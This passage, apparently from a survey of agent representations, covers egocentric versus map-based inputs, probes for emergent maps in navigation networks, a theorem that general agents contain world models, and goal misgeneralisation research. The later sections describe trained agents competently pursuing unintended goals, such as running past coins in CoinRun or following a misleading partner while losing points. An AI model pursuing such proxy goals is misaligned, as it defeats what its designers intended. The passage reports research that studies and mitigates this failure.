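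Labash and colleagues first removed movement from the task. Using the correct answers, they trained a neural network to judge from the starting positions whether the dominant could see the food. The network was right more than 90% of the time after four passes through the training data with an allocentric view, but only about 83% of the time after twenty passes with an egocentric one.

The number of starting positions may explain why. The dominant and the food start on different squares of the same five-by-five area, and the dominant can face four ways, which makes 25 × 24 × 4 = 2,400 arrangements. The subordinate starts in any of 11 rows, always facing the same way. In an allocentric view, the dominant and the food stay on the same squares whichever row the subordinate is in. The egocentric view, which removes repetition in Asterix, adds it here, because each arrangement appears in 11 different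 places although the answer is the same in all of them.

The question is about the dominant and the food, so the subordinate is the wrong anchor, like the distractor in Tag. The dominant would probably have been a better anchor, because it sees everything in the half of the grid in front of it. If positions were given relative to the dominant's location and heading, the network would only have to check whether the food is ahead of the dominant or behind it. Labash and colleagues didn't try this.

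They then used reinforcement learning to train agents to go and get the food, and the result was reversed. They paired each view with each of two sets of actions: moving by compass direction, or moving forward, backward, left and right. Only the agent with both an egocentric view and egocentric actions did well. It ate the food in 93% of the cases where it should have, and left it alone in 99% of the cases where it shouldn't have eaten it. One of the other combinations got the food only a third of the time.

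An agent with an egocentric view can see that the food is straight ahead, but it can't use this if its actions are "north" and "east" and nothing in the view shows which way it is facing. An agent with a map and compass actions has all the information it needs, but it must learn to subtract its own position from the food's, the same operation that Derstroff's transformer failed to learn in Tag. Labash and colleagues could also tell from the internal activity of three of the four agents whether the dominant could see the food. At least two of the unsuccessful agents had therefore worked out whether the dominant could see the food, but failed to turn this into the right movements.

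These results come from a very simple setting in which the food was always within the subordinate's field of view. Labash and colleagues compare the task to walking towards a building already in sight. A map would be more useful for finding a building round the corner.

### Skills that work in more than one task

Konidaris and Barto (2006), in *Building Portable Options*, had already applied the idea of transfer to whole skills. In reinforcement learning, an option is a skill that an agent can use as if it were a single action. It consists of a policy and conditions for starting and stopping. If a robot learns to go through a door using building coordinates, it can't use that option in another building, where the doors have different coordinates.

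Konidaris and Barto therefore distinguish two descriptions of the robot's situation. The problem-space describes it in terms specific to the task, such as a position on the floor plan. The agent-space contains only sensations that are present in every task and always mean the same thing, such as the distances the robot's sonars measure. An option for doors that starts, runs and stops based on sonar distances can work in any building, and Konidaris and Barto point out that this is true even when the tasks have different problem-spaces.

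This is Agre's passive transfer applied to learned skills, with its limits stated more clearly. If a sensation is missing in the new task or means something else there, the skill won't transfer. A robot that learned about doors from sonar would be stuck in a building with glass doors if its sonar couldn't detect glass. The designer also has to pick the right sensations. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) instead builds an agent-centred description from predictions of what will happen to the agent. Skills learned in this form from demonstrations considerably sped up learning in new tasks.

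Portable skills aren't enough for planning a route. A robot may know that going through a door takes it into another room, but not that this door leads to the kitchen. James, Rosman and Konidaris prove in *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* that an agent can plan with an egocentric description once it adds information about the particular problem. Their agent learns the egocentric part once and then, for each new task, learns only how it applies there.

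*Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to human-level performance* (Giammarino, Dunne and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when a foraging agent has only one kind of information. People collected coins in a virtual field 160 metres across. Most of the coins lay in four clusters, and each coin was visible only within 8 metres. Programs first learned to imitate recordings of these people, then improved through reinforcement learning. Each program's input was its coordinates in the field, whether a coin was in view, and the direction of the nearest visible coin.

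With all this information, 78% of the programs outperformed the average person. When Giammarino and colleagues removed the facts about visible coins, reinforcement no longer improved on imitation, and the programs fell short of the human level. When they removed the coordinates instead, the programs did worse still. This is perceptual aliasing again, since the programs could not tell apart places with no coin in view and had no memory for tracking their position.

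### Where should a robot's hand measure from?

Robot designers face the same choice with actions. Many robots now learn from human demonstrations and choose several movements at once, which researchers call a chunk. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) distinguishes three ways of expressing them. Suppose a robot's hand is at the 50-centimetre mark on a shelf and has to move right in three steps of 3 centimetres to reach a bottle. The last column shows the commands it needs if the hand and the bottle both start 20 centimetres further along:

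| Actions | Measured from | Commands | Commands after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | A fixed point | 53, 56, 59 | 73, 76, 79 |
| Relative | Where the hand was when the robot chose the chunk | 3, 6, 9 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Delta | Where the hand is at each step | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |

Relative and delta commands both stay the same, but their errors build up differently. If every command is 1 centimetre too large, after three commands the hand is 1 centimetre off with relative commands and 3 centimetres off with delta commands. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the worst possible error grows in proportion to the length of the chunk for delta commands and stays constant for the other two.

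Feng and colleagues also ran more than 13,000 trials on real robots, with tasks such as picking up a cup and putting it down elsewhere. They compared absolute with relative commands for two kinds of learning program, giving the commands either as hand positions or as joint angles. Relative commands did better in all four combinations, with average scores of 78 to 88 out of 100, compared with 63 to 80 for absolute commands. Relative joint angles did best when a program trained at length for one robot. Hand positions did better when a program had to work on different robots, because the same joint angles put the hands of two different arms in different places.

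Measuring movements relative to the hand even lets a robot learn from a person who isn't using a robot. *AIRoA-0* (2026) uses demonstrations from people carrying a pair of grippers. It expresses each movement relative to the gripper, and describes the current state by where one gripper is relative to the other. None of these measurements refers to a robot's base or joints, so they can be recorded without a robot and used to train policies for different arms.

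If a two-handed robot uses a separate frame for each hand, nothing in its commands relates one hand to the other. *Pixel* (2026) compares this arrangement with measuring both hands from the robot's head. Its final policy uses a third arrangement, in which the head and both hands share a frame that the program constructs at the start of each chunk. For a system with several moving parts, the most useful frame may be one that isn't attached to any of them.

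A robot can also lose too much by ignoring where it is. Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *When Absolute State Fails*, trained a robot on rails to pick up fallen bottles in a convenience-store shelf and stand them upright. They changed only how the program encoded the robot's position on the rails:

| Position on the rails | Success from familiar positions | Success from new positions |
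|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 5% | 0% |
| Measured from where the attempt started | 50% | 25% |
| Left out, with movements relative to the current position | 20% | 20% |

When given absolute positions, the robot moved so dangerously in new places that Alvarez and colleagues stopped the test and scored it zero. Without any position, it did equally well in familiar and new places, as expected from the argument about shifting, but not very well in either. Measuring position from where the robot started each attempt worked best, although its success rate halved in new places. The robot then gets the same numbers wherever along the shelves it begins, but can still track how far it has moved. There were few trials, so the difference between 25% and 20% means little.

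Whether absolute or relative commands fail depends on what moves. When the convenience-store robot starts at another shelf, the bottle it has to pick up is at that shelf too, so the distance between them is about the same, but the old absolute target is wrong. If only the arm starts somewhere else and the object stays where it was, the absolute target is still right and repeating the learned relative movement would miss the object.

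## Do agents trained without a map build one anyway?

Some agents do. Designers choose what an agent observes, but not what its neural network infers from those observations or keeps in memory. An agent designed without a world model may therefore have one by the end of training, and researchers have to examine the network to find out.

### Looking for a map in a network

At each step, a network holds hundreds or thousands of numbers called activations, and an agent's memory consists of the activations it carries from one step to the next. None of them is labelled "map" or "position". Researchers look for such information with a probe, a simple formula fitted to the activations. They let the trained agent move around, record its activations and true position at every step, and find the weights w and b that make a formula like this one most accurate:

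x̂ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h's are activations and x̂ is the predicted position along one axis. The researchers then test the formula on journeys they did not use to fit it.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information. But Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, point out that this may be trivial. They imagine a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into movements. Suppose a probe can read the robot's place on the floor plan from this network. Their criteria suggest four checks:

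| Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The position was already easy to read from the camera image | Fit the same kind of probe to the image |
| The network's task was to report its position | Try to read the position from the output |
| Even an untrained network would preserve this information | Fit a probe to a network with random weights |
| The network contains the position but doesn't use it | Change the position in the activations and watch what the robot does |

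The last check is an intervention, such as altering the activations so that the probe reads "hall" when the robot is in the kitchen. If the robot then turns as it would in the hall, the network uses this information to steer, at least in the cases tested. The network may still have other records of the robot's position, and a large alteration may produce activations that never occur in normal use. A failed probe proves little, because the network may hold the information in a form that the probe can't detect.

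### A blind agent in an unfamiliar house

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train agents to navigate simulated copies of real houses without sight, hearing or touch. Each agent receives its goal's position and its own position and heading, all measured relative to where it started. It also receives a signal when it is within half a metre of the goal. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop, and it must stop within 20 centimetres of the goal.

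In houses they had not trained in, the agents succeeded 95.1% of the time, but their routes were inefficient. Wijmans and colleagues scored each successful journey by dividing the shortest possible distance by the distance travelled, so walking 16 metres when 10 would do scores 62.5%. Failures scored zero. The agents averaged 62.9%, while a simple program that heads for the goal and follows walls around obstacles scored 46%, even though it was told the better way around each one.

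The agents also mostly followed walls. They had no collision sensor, but a probe could detect recent collisions from an agent's memory with 98% accuracy. An agent can infer a collision when it tries to move forward and its position doesn't change as expected. Agents without memory almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps, in which the agents travelled 89 metres on average.

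Wijmans and colleagues looked for a map by training a separate network to draw a floor plan from an agent's final memory. They compared each drawing with the real plan by dividing the area of overlap by the total area the two covered. The average was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for drawings from the memory of an untrained agent moved along the same path. Training therefore made the memory more informative about the layout, though the plans were rough. Some of the detail probably came from patterns in house layouts that the drawing network had learned. For example, when an agent had followed one wall, the network often drew a second wall parallel to it, making a corridor.

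Wijmans and colleagues then gave the first agent's final memory to a second agent, which they trained to make the same journey. The second agent scored 85.0%. It left out the first agent's detours and sometimes cut across areas where the first agent had never been. The memory was equally useful for the journey back.

The difference between 62.9% and 85.0% overstates what the memory contributed. Agents that started with a blank memory, or with one from an untrained agent, scored only 13 points less than the second agent. They did better than the first agent partly because the test left out the journeys on which the first agent had failed. The 13-point gap is still good evidence that the memory contains the layout of the house in a usable form. But the second agent had learned to read this memory, much as a probe does, so its shortcuts don't prove that the first agent could have taken them.

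### When no map appears

Wijmans and colleagues found no clear map in the memories of agents with a depth camera. Floor plans drawn from a trained agent's memory scored slightly lower on the overlap measure than those from an untrained agent's (40.1% against 42.9%), though another measure favoured the trained agent. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that an agent learns to build a map only if the task has no easier solution. This fits Brooks's idea that a robot that can look again has less need to remember. Blind agents that trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorised its shortest routes and failed every time in other houses.

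Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents to find food and water and avoid predators in a world of 96 by 96 squares, of which the agents could see only 9 by 11 at a time. The researchers also trained the agents to report their own position. The agents explored and later returned directly to places with food. A probe could read from an agent's memory its position relative to its starting point, including its position 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. When the researchers removed the position-reporting task, the agents did worse in large worlds and the probe did no better than chance, so the reward for surviving had not been enough to produce a record of position.

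The blind agents didn't have to work out their position either, because a sensor supplied it. They did have to learn the layout of the house.

### Moving a taxi on its own map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan from its starting point, destination and previous turns. The street map they reconstructed from its predictions was full of impossible streets, so they concluded that the network had not learned the real map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later used interventions to study the same network, which they call TaxiGPT.

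However, Beckmann and colleagues found a pattern of activations inside the network for each of 4,516 intersections. They replaced the pattern for the taxi's current intersection with the pattern for one next to its destination. If the network used these patterns as positions on a map, its next turn should be the one that leads from the substituted intersection to the destination. The network made that turn in at least one test for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. One success per intersection is a lenient standard, but it would be hard to meet so widely if the patterns had no effect on the network's turns.

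They also found a "goal compass", which represents the direction from the taxi's current intersection to the destination. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. The network therefore combines a fixed map with a direction measured from the taxi.

The impossible streets appeared because the patterns for different intersections overlap. On long journeys far from the destination, the pattern for the current intersection can become so weak that another intersection's pattern is stronger. The network then predicts a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Strengthening the correct pattern made these errors much less likely. Bad directions therefore don't prove that a network lacks a map, since it may have a good map but misidentify its location on it.

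Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for predictions instead of a layout. Their agent learned to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without a designed world model. For every square on the board, a probe could read from the agent's memory whether it would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The same kind of probe did far worse when it was given the board instead of the agent's memory. Changing the agent's activations could make it form and carry out a different plan. A Sokoban player can always see where the boxes are, and this network had learned to represent where they would go, which it couldn't see.

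### A theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that some agents must have a predictive model. Their theorem concerns the probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. It makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
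- The agent observes the whole state, and always takes the same action if its history and goal are the same.
- The agent accepts goals that consist of a sequence of steps, or a choice between sequences. The longest sequence has n steps.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If the best possible is 80% and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

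The proof recovers the probabilities by giving the agent goals and observing its first action. Suppose a sticky door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it, and we want to find this out without touching the door. We give the robot a choice of two goals: turn left now, then push the closed door on ten occasions and have it open at most six times; or turn right now, then push it on ten occasions and have it open more than six times. The robot's first turn reveals which alternative it has chosen. We then repeat the question with other numbers in place of six:

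| Number in the question | Chance of "at most" | Chance of "more than" | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A perfect robot would switch from right to left at seven only if the door's chance of opening were between about 65% and 74%. With 100 pushes, a switch at 70 would narrow the range to between about 69% and 70%. Similar questions about every state and action would recover the whole model.

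An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, so the estimate is less exact. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. For P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. If n rises to 401, the limit halves. An agent that can achieve longer goals must therefore encode a more accurate model.

They also prove that the theorem doesn't extend to agents that only have to achieve goals immediately after their first action. Suppose either of two buttons might open a door at once. A robot that presses the better button acts optimally, but it would make the same choice whether the buttons worked 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. We therefore can't infer useful bounds on either probability from its behaviour.

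Real agents are unlikely to meet the required standard for every goal. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover a model that was accurate on average, and its accuracy improved as the agents became able to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't observe everything. An agent that chooses partly at random must still favour the more likely alternative when the difference is large enough, so the probabilities of its actions reveal what a single choice reveals for a deterministic agent.

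### Pengi, Herbert and the theorem

The theorem doesn't apply to Pengi or Herbert, because neither takes a goal as input. Nobody can ask Herbert to collect at most six cans, so nobody can extract a model from it this way. The exemption for immediate goals doesn't describe them either, because Pengi's two-ice-cube trick and Herbert's trip home take many steps, even though each machine chooses only its next move. They don't need a general predictive model because their designers worked out the right responses in advance. Toto, which has a designed map, is closer to the theorem's kind of agent because a user can choose where it goes.

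Richens and colleagues present their result as an answer to Brooks and conclude that there is no "model-free path to general agents". In the question about the door, looking at the world isn't enough, because the robot has to turn left or right before it first pushes the door, and nothing it can see at that moment shows how often the door will open. A robot of Brooks's kind that could achieve such a wide range of goals would have to contain this knowledge somewhere.

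The theorem doesn't show where the knowledge is stored, and it could be spread throughout the robot's wiring. Richens and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't shown that an agent uses its model to plan. Brooks mainly objected to a central store of symbols, which the theorem doesn't require. But the theorem does count against the more ambitious hope that a general agent could avoid learning how the world behaves.

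### A map with the agent on it

An agent can have a map without representing itself as one object among others. The blind agents' coordinates start from wherever each journey began. Suppose an agent starts five metres from a wall and walks two metres towards it. In an egocentric frame, the agent is still at 0 and the wall is now at 3. In the blind agent's frame, the agent is at 2 and the wall is still at 5. Although the agent's starting position sets the origin of this frame, a floor plan measured from that origin need not show the agent.

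TaxiGPT marks a position on a fixed map, but the map has only one taxi, so the network never has to distinguish its own taxi from another. Similarly, Pengi normally has only one penguin to follow.

The theorem implies more about the board with two penguins, although Richens and colleagues don't discuss such cases. The command "up" moves only one of the penguins, and a predictive model has to specify which one. An agent that met the theorem's conditions on that board would therefore have to encode which penguin it controlled, though it would not need a separate component to do so.

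*Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of a machine that picks itself out from others. A fixed camera films a humanoid robot next to a person or an identical robot. The robot receives its own joint angles and the outlines of both bodies, but no label showing which is its own. During training, it learns to match its joint angles with a picture from the same moment and not with those from other moments. Only its own body reliably matches the joint angles, so it learns to recognise that one.

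The robot chose correctly in 99.7% of tests with a person and in 99.5% of simulated tests with an identical robot. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two general-purpose AI models given the same scenes and joint angles, were right only 43% to 63% of the time. The method resembles a check Pengi could use to identify which penguin it controls. The method would presumably fail if two identical robots moved in unison.

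Chen and colleagues then used the chosen outlines to train a model of which points in space the robot's body occupies for any set of joint angles. With this model, the robot reached and touched a lamp in 44 of 50 trials, and reached it through a hole in a board in 10 of 14. When they swapped some of the outlines, the model began to include ghostly body parts where the other body stood. The results show a robot can learn a useful self-model without labels, but Chen and colleagues designed the training to produce one.

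Self-models may appear without such a design, though the evidence is weaker. In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) trained simulated robots to walk, wiggle and bob in turn. In each robot's network, the largest group of neurons that were active together changed less than the rest when the task changed. Damaging this group also harmed the learning of a new task more than damaging other neurons did. They call the group a "self", arguing that the robot is the only thing all the tasks have in common. But the simulated physics, including gravity, also stayed the same, so the group may encode that. Even if it encodes the body, these tests don't show that it represents the robot as one thing among others.

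*Neural Fields as World Models* (2026) describes a network that learned to predict how an arm and a ball would move. Some of its channels became about twice as active over the arm as reconstructing the image required, although nobody had labelled the arm. The network thus distinguished the agent's body from another object, partly because its designers had built in channels that respond to motor commands.

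Two other studies found the agent's position encoded alongside those of other things. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), probes of language models moving around a grid recovered the rough positions of the agent and its goal, but little about the walls. But the researchers supplied the label "agent", so a successful probe doesn't show that the model treats that square as its own position. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) comes closer to showing that an agent represents itself among others. In networks that learned to explore mazes with a partner, some units responded to the agent's own location and others to its partner's.

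## What goal does such a system pursue when it is moved to a new setting?

A system that contains no statement of its goal pursues whatever its wiring or training has tied its actions to. In familiar surroundings, this is usually what the designer wanted, but when the system is moved to a new setting, it may competently pursue something nobody intended.

People do this too. Agre's friend with the dry nose had two habits with different targets, but a record of his walks would not have shown this until somebody moved the water cooler. After that, he went to the new spot when he was thirsty and to the old one when his nose was dry. Agre's own coffee mug was also serving as a paperweight, and when he picked it up, his newspaper blew away. He thinks such mistakes normally happen when one object has two roles, but that people can learn from them. Someone who has lost a newspaper this way may begin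 to notice that the cup is also the paperweight, or use something else to hold the paper down.

### Three readings of one habit

Suppose a robot fetches water from a cooler by the office window but has no explicit representation of its goal. An observer could describe its implicit goal in at least three ways: going to whatever currently supplies water (the role reading), going to that particular cooler (the individual reading), or going to some feature that has always accompanied the water, such as a blue bottle or the place by the window (the sign reading).

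While the cooler stays full and by the window, all three readings predict every journey equally well, so watching a thousand more journeys would give an observer no reason to prefer one of them. To separate the readings, suppose the staff install a tap in the kitchen, move the empty cooler to a storeroom and put a plant by the window:

| Reading | Where the robot now goes for water |
|---|---|
| Role | The tap in the kitchen |
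| Individual | The empty cooler in the storeroom |
| Sign (the place) | The plant by the window |

The friend's dry-nose habit followed a sign, the place where the cooler had stood. His thirst is consistent with either of the other interpretations, because the same cooler still supplied the water.

Agre meant deictic representation to identify things by their roles, but a machine can detect what fills a role only through a feature it can sense. It therefore pursues the role only while the feature and the role occur together.

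Agre recognised how much this depends on the surroundings. Everyday life is fairly dependable because people keep things in order, and Pengo is even more dependable because its rules never change. He contrasts both with being hunted or at war, where "the way you represent the world is your Achilles' heel" and an enemy can exploit the "unarticulated assumptions behind your reasoning".

### Pengi and Herbert in changed surroundings

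Agre expected Pengi to cope with small changes in how the bees fly. If the changes were substantial, he conceded, Pengi "would not be able to formulate the new representations" it needed. The designs of Pengi and Herbert, the robot that collected soda cans, allow more specific predictions. Those below are derived from the designs and not from experiments:

| Change | What the designers would presumably want | What the machine responds to | Predicted behaviour |
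|---|---|---|---|
| Pengi: the nearest bee can neither sting nor kick | Deal with dangerous bees first | Any bee near the penguin | Deals with the harmless bee first |
| Pengi: a second penguin joins the game | Protect the penguin that Pengi controls | Any penguin | May steer its own penguin by the position of the other |
| Pengi with a real camera: some bees look like ice cubes | Avoid and kill them | The usual appearance of a bee | Neither avoids nor attacks them |
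| Herbert: full cans on the desks | Leave them | A can-like shape | Takes them, if its arm can lift them |
| Herbert: cans on a shop shelf | Leave them | A can-like shape | Takes them off the shelf, but probably can't get them home |

In ordinary games, nearness is a good sign of danger. Pengi's simplified code ranks bees by nearness alone, and none of its operators checks whether a bee can sting. In a game where some bees are harmless, Pengi could keep attending to one of them while a dangerous bee approached.

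Agre and Chapman's Pengi reads each object's kind from the game's data, so making bees look like ice cubes would not affect it. If it used a camera instead, `marks-bee?` would return "no" for a disguised bee, and Pengi would never treat it as the current bee. Pengi also wouldn't try to kick the bee as if it were a cube, at least while the bee was flying, because a usable cube has to be stationary. The bee could fly up to the penguin and sting it.

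Herbert cannot sense whether a can is empty or whether anybody still wants it. In the office, finding a can on a desk was a good enough sign that it was rubbish. Cans on a shop shelf are not rubbish, so Herbert's skills would still work there but serve the wrong goal. In a new building, its skill at getting home would itself fail, because its rules for doing so refer to particular doors and compass directions.

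The individual reading hardly applies to these machines. Pengi follows a particular bee while a marker is on it, and Herbert keeps a particular can while its hand is closed. Once the marker moves or the hand opens, neither machine has a record it could use to find the same bee or can again.

### A coin at the end of the level

Engineers can make such predictions about Pengi and Herbert because they know what each part responds to. They don't know this about a trained network, so researchers change the setting and watch what the agent does. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in the new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its trainers intended.

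Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. It trained on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

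Every level had a new coin, so the agent could not have been seeking one particular coin. The moved coin still filled the role, because it still brought the reward, but the agent had learned to follow a sign instead. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a replication in which such an agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible. The agent apparently got coins only by bumping into them on the way.

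The agent could have learned to go to the wall at the end of the level or simply to move right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to find out which. In all 114 cases the agent went through the wall and kept going, which showed that it had learned to move right.

The training method uses an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character was just left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The actor and critic had therefore learned different cues, neither of which was the coin. An engineer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

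Measuring positions relative to the agent would not obviously have helped. Such measurements protect an agent against a shift of the whole scene, but "keep moving right" is already a rule about direction relative to the agent.

In another game, the agent collected keys to open chests. Each chest used up one key, and the agent was rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Langosco and colleagues then gave the agent twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half.

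The game displays the agent's collected keys in the top right corner of the screen. Occasionally, the agent spent the rest of the game trying to collect these displayed keys, leaving the remaining chests closed. Since a picture of a key it already has can't fill the role of a key it needs, this is unusually direct evidence that the agent was responding to how keys look.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to collect keys because this brought more frequent success than opening chests, and because the two went together in training. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar-looking failure in another game, where an agent stayed on the top rung of a ladder instead of going on to the key. That failure came from a faulty reward for being on the rung, whereas the reward in keys and chests was correct throughout.

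### Shields without monsters, and a misleading partner

Shah and colleagues tested a case in which a role disappears. Their agent moved around a grid, gaining a point for each apple and losing a point whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields. When a monster ran into an agent with a shield, the monster and the shield both vanished. One agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

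A shield is useful only while there are monsters to stop, but the agent trained on short games had little experience of a board without monsters. Agents trained on games of 100 and 200 steps behaved almost identically, because both had experienced such a board. The agent trained on short games did not ignore apples entirely, so its behaviour fell somewhere between pursuing the intended goal and simply collecting shields.

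An agent can also follow a guide it shouldn't. Shah and colleagues describe an agent from earlier research that must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from game to game. It gains points when it visits the correct next sphere and loses points when it visits a wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner left.

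Shah and colleagues then replaced this partner with one that always chose a wrong order. The agent kept following it, steering around obstacles while losing more and more points. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1. The agent's input included its past rewards, so it had the information needed to tell that something was wrong.

In Agre's style, one might call the agent's target the-partner-I-am-following, which fits both the training partner and the new one. The designers wanted the agent to follow the-partner-who-knows-the-order, but the only partner in training knew the order, so training didn't distinguish the two descriptions. The agent readily followed the new partner, even though that partner was no guide to the order. This counts against the reading that the agent's target was one particular partner, and against the reading that it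 was whichever partner filled the role of guide.

When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They did not count this failure in a new setting as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent was no longer doing anything well.

### How many exceptions does training need?

The obvious remedy is to separate the sign from the role during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in only 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and it then found coins throughout the level. For the agent with the misleading partner, they repeat a suggestion from that agent's creators to train it with a wider variety of partners. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that kept learning in the changed levels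 without rewards.

A few exceptions in training don't always stop a system from relying on a cue that usually marks its goal. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then varied the training by letting the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The larger the region, the better the mouse did in tests where the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but it kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

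*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why training can produce a mouse that goes to the corner rather than to the cheese. Suppose the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one level in a hundred. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops when the mouse is within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce this mouse.

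They propose training that looks for the levels where the agent falls furthest short. The regret in a level is the best possible score minus the score the agent gets:

regret = best possible score − agent's score

A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a large regret when it isn't. A program that selects high-regret levels will therefore give the mouse more and more levels where the cheese is elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, its average score is within ε of the best possible for any later mixture of the same levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level.

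They tested this on small mazes. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to ignore the corner only if the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the levels. In a second task, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough. In a version of keys and chests, ordinary training again needed about 10%. With regret-based training, 1% was enough in the corner task, and some versions needed less.

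Regret-based training has to find the exceptional levels before it can repeat them. Most versions failed when these levels were too rare, though one succeeded even when the original set had none, if it could create them by editing other levels. Regret-based training also has to estimate the best possible score in each level. In keys and chests, one version used the best score the agent had reached so far. The agent seldom scored well by chance in levels with few chests, so this version underestimated the agent's regret there and did worse than ordinary training. A version that calculated the true best score succeeded whenever the training set contained any exceptional levels, but designers usually can't calculate that score for a complicated task.

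The method also needs a reward that is correct in unusual levels. Moving the cheese during training can help an agent learn that the cheese matters and the corner doesn't, but only if the designer has supplied a reward that distinguishes the two.

### Which sign does the agent follow?

Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so colour influenced its choice more than shape. The mouse had been rewarded in training only for reaching things that were both yellow and a line, so the rewards did not favour one feature over the other.

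Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents had one target each, and the other 96 learned a second target after the first. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, giving it 100 attempts at each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

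They found that shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. Crosses had the strongest effect and the colour black the weakest. Both teams used image-processing networks and the same general training method, so the difference may be due to the objects. It is unwise to assume that an agent will always generalise by shape or always by colour.

Earlier targets also continued to matter after an agent had learned a new one. Brown and Young account for this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises both until the target's total reaches a fixed level. In a simplified case with a level of 4, where colours and shapes are equally easy to learn, an agent that trains first on a red cross and then on a red ring changes like this:

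| After training on | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Then a red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |

When the second stage begins, the red ring already has a value of 2 because it is red. It needs only 2 more, which the model divides equally between red and ring. The agent ends up valuing crosses more than rings, although its latest target was a ring. If black has no value, the model predicts that when the agent reaches either a black cross or a black ring, it will go to the cross about 73% of the time.

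Brown and Young's full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others. When they fitted it only to agents with one target, it successfully predicted the choices of agents with two. But they trained each agent only once and used only one type of network, and the objects in their mazes had no function beyond the reward. The model predicts which signs an agent will follow, but does not predict whether the agent could learn to recognise a role that different-looking objects can fill.

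### Robots that reach for the old place

Robots that follow written instructions show the same ambiguity on a larger scale. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested several vision-language-action models in *LIBERO-PRO*. The models succeeded more than 90% of the time on a standard set of simulated tasks, but their success rate fell as low as zero after changes such as moving the objects.

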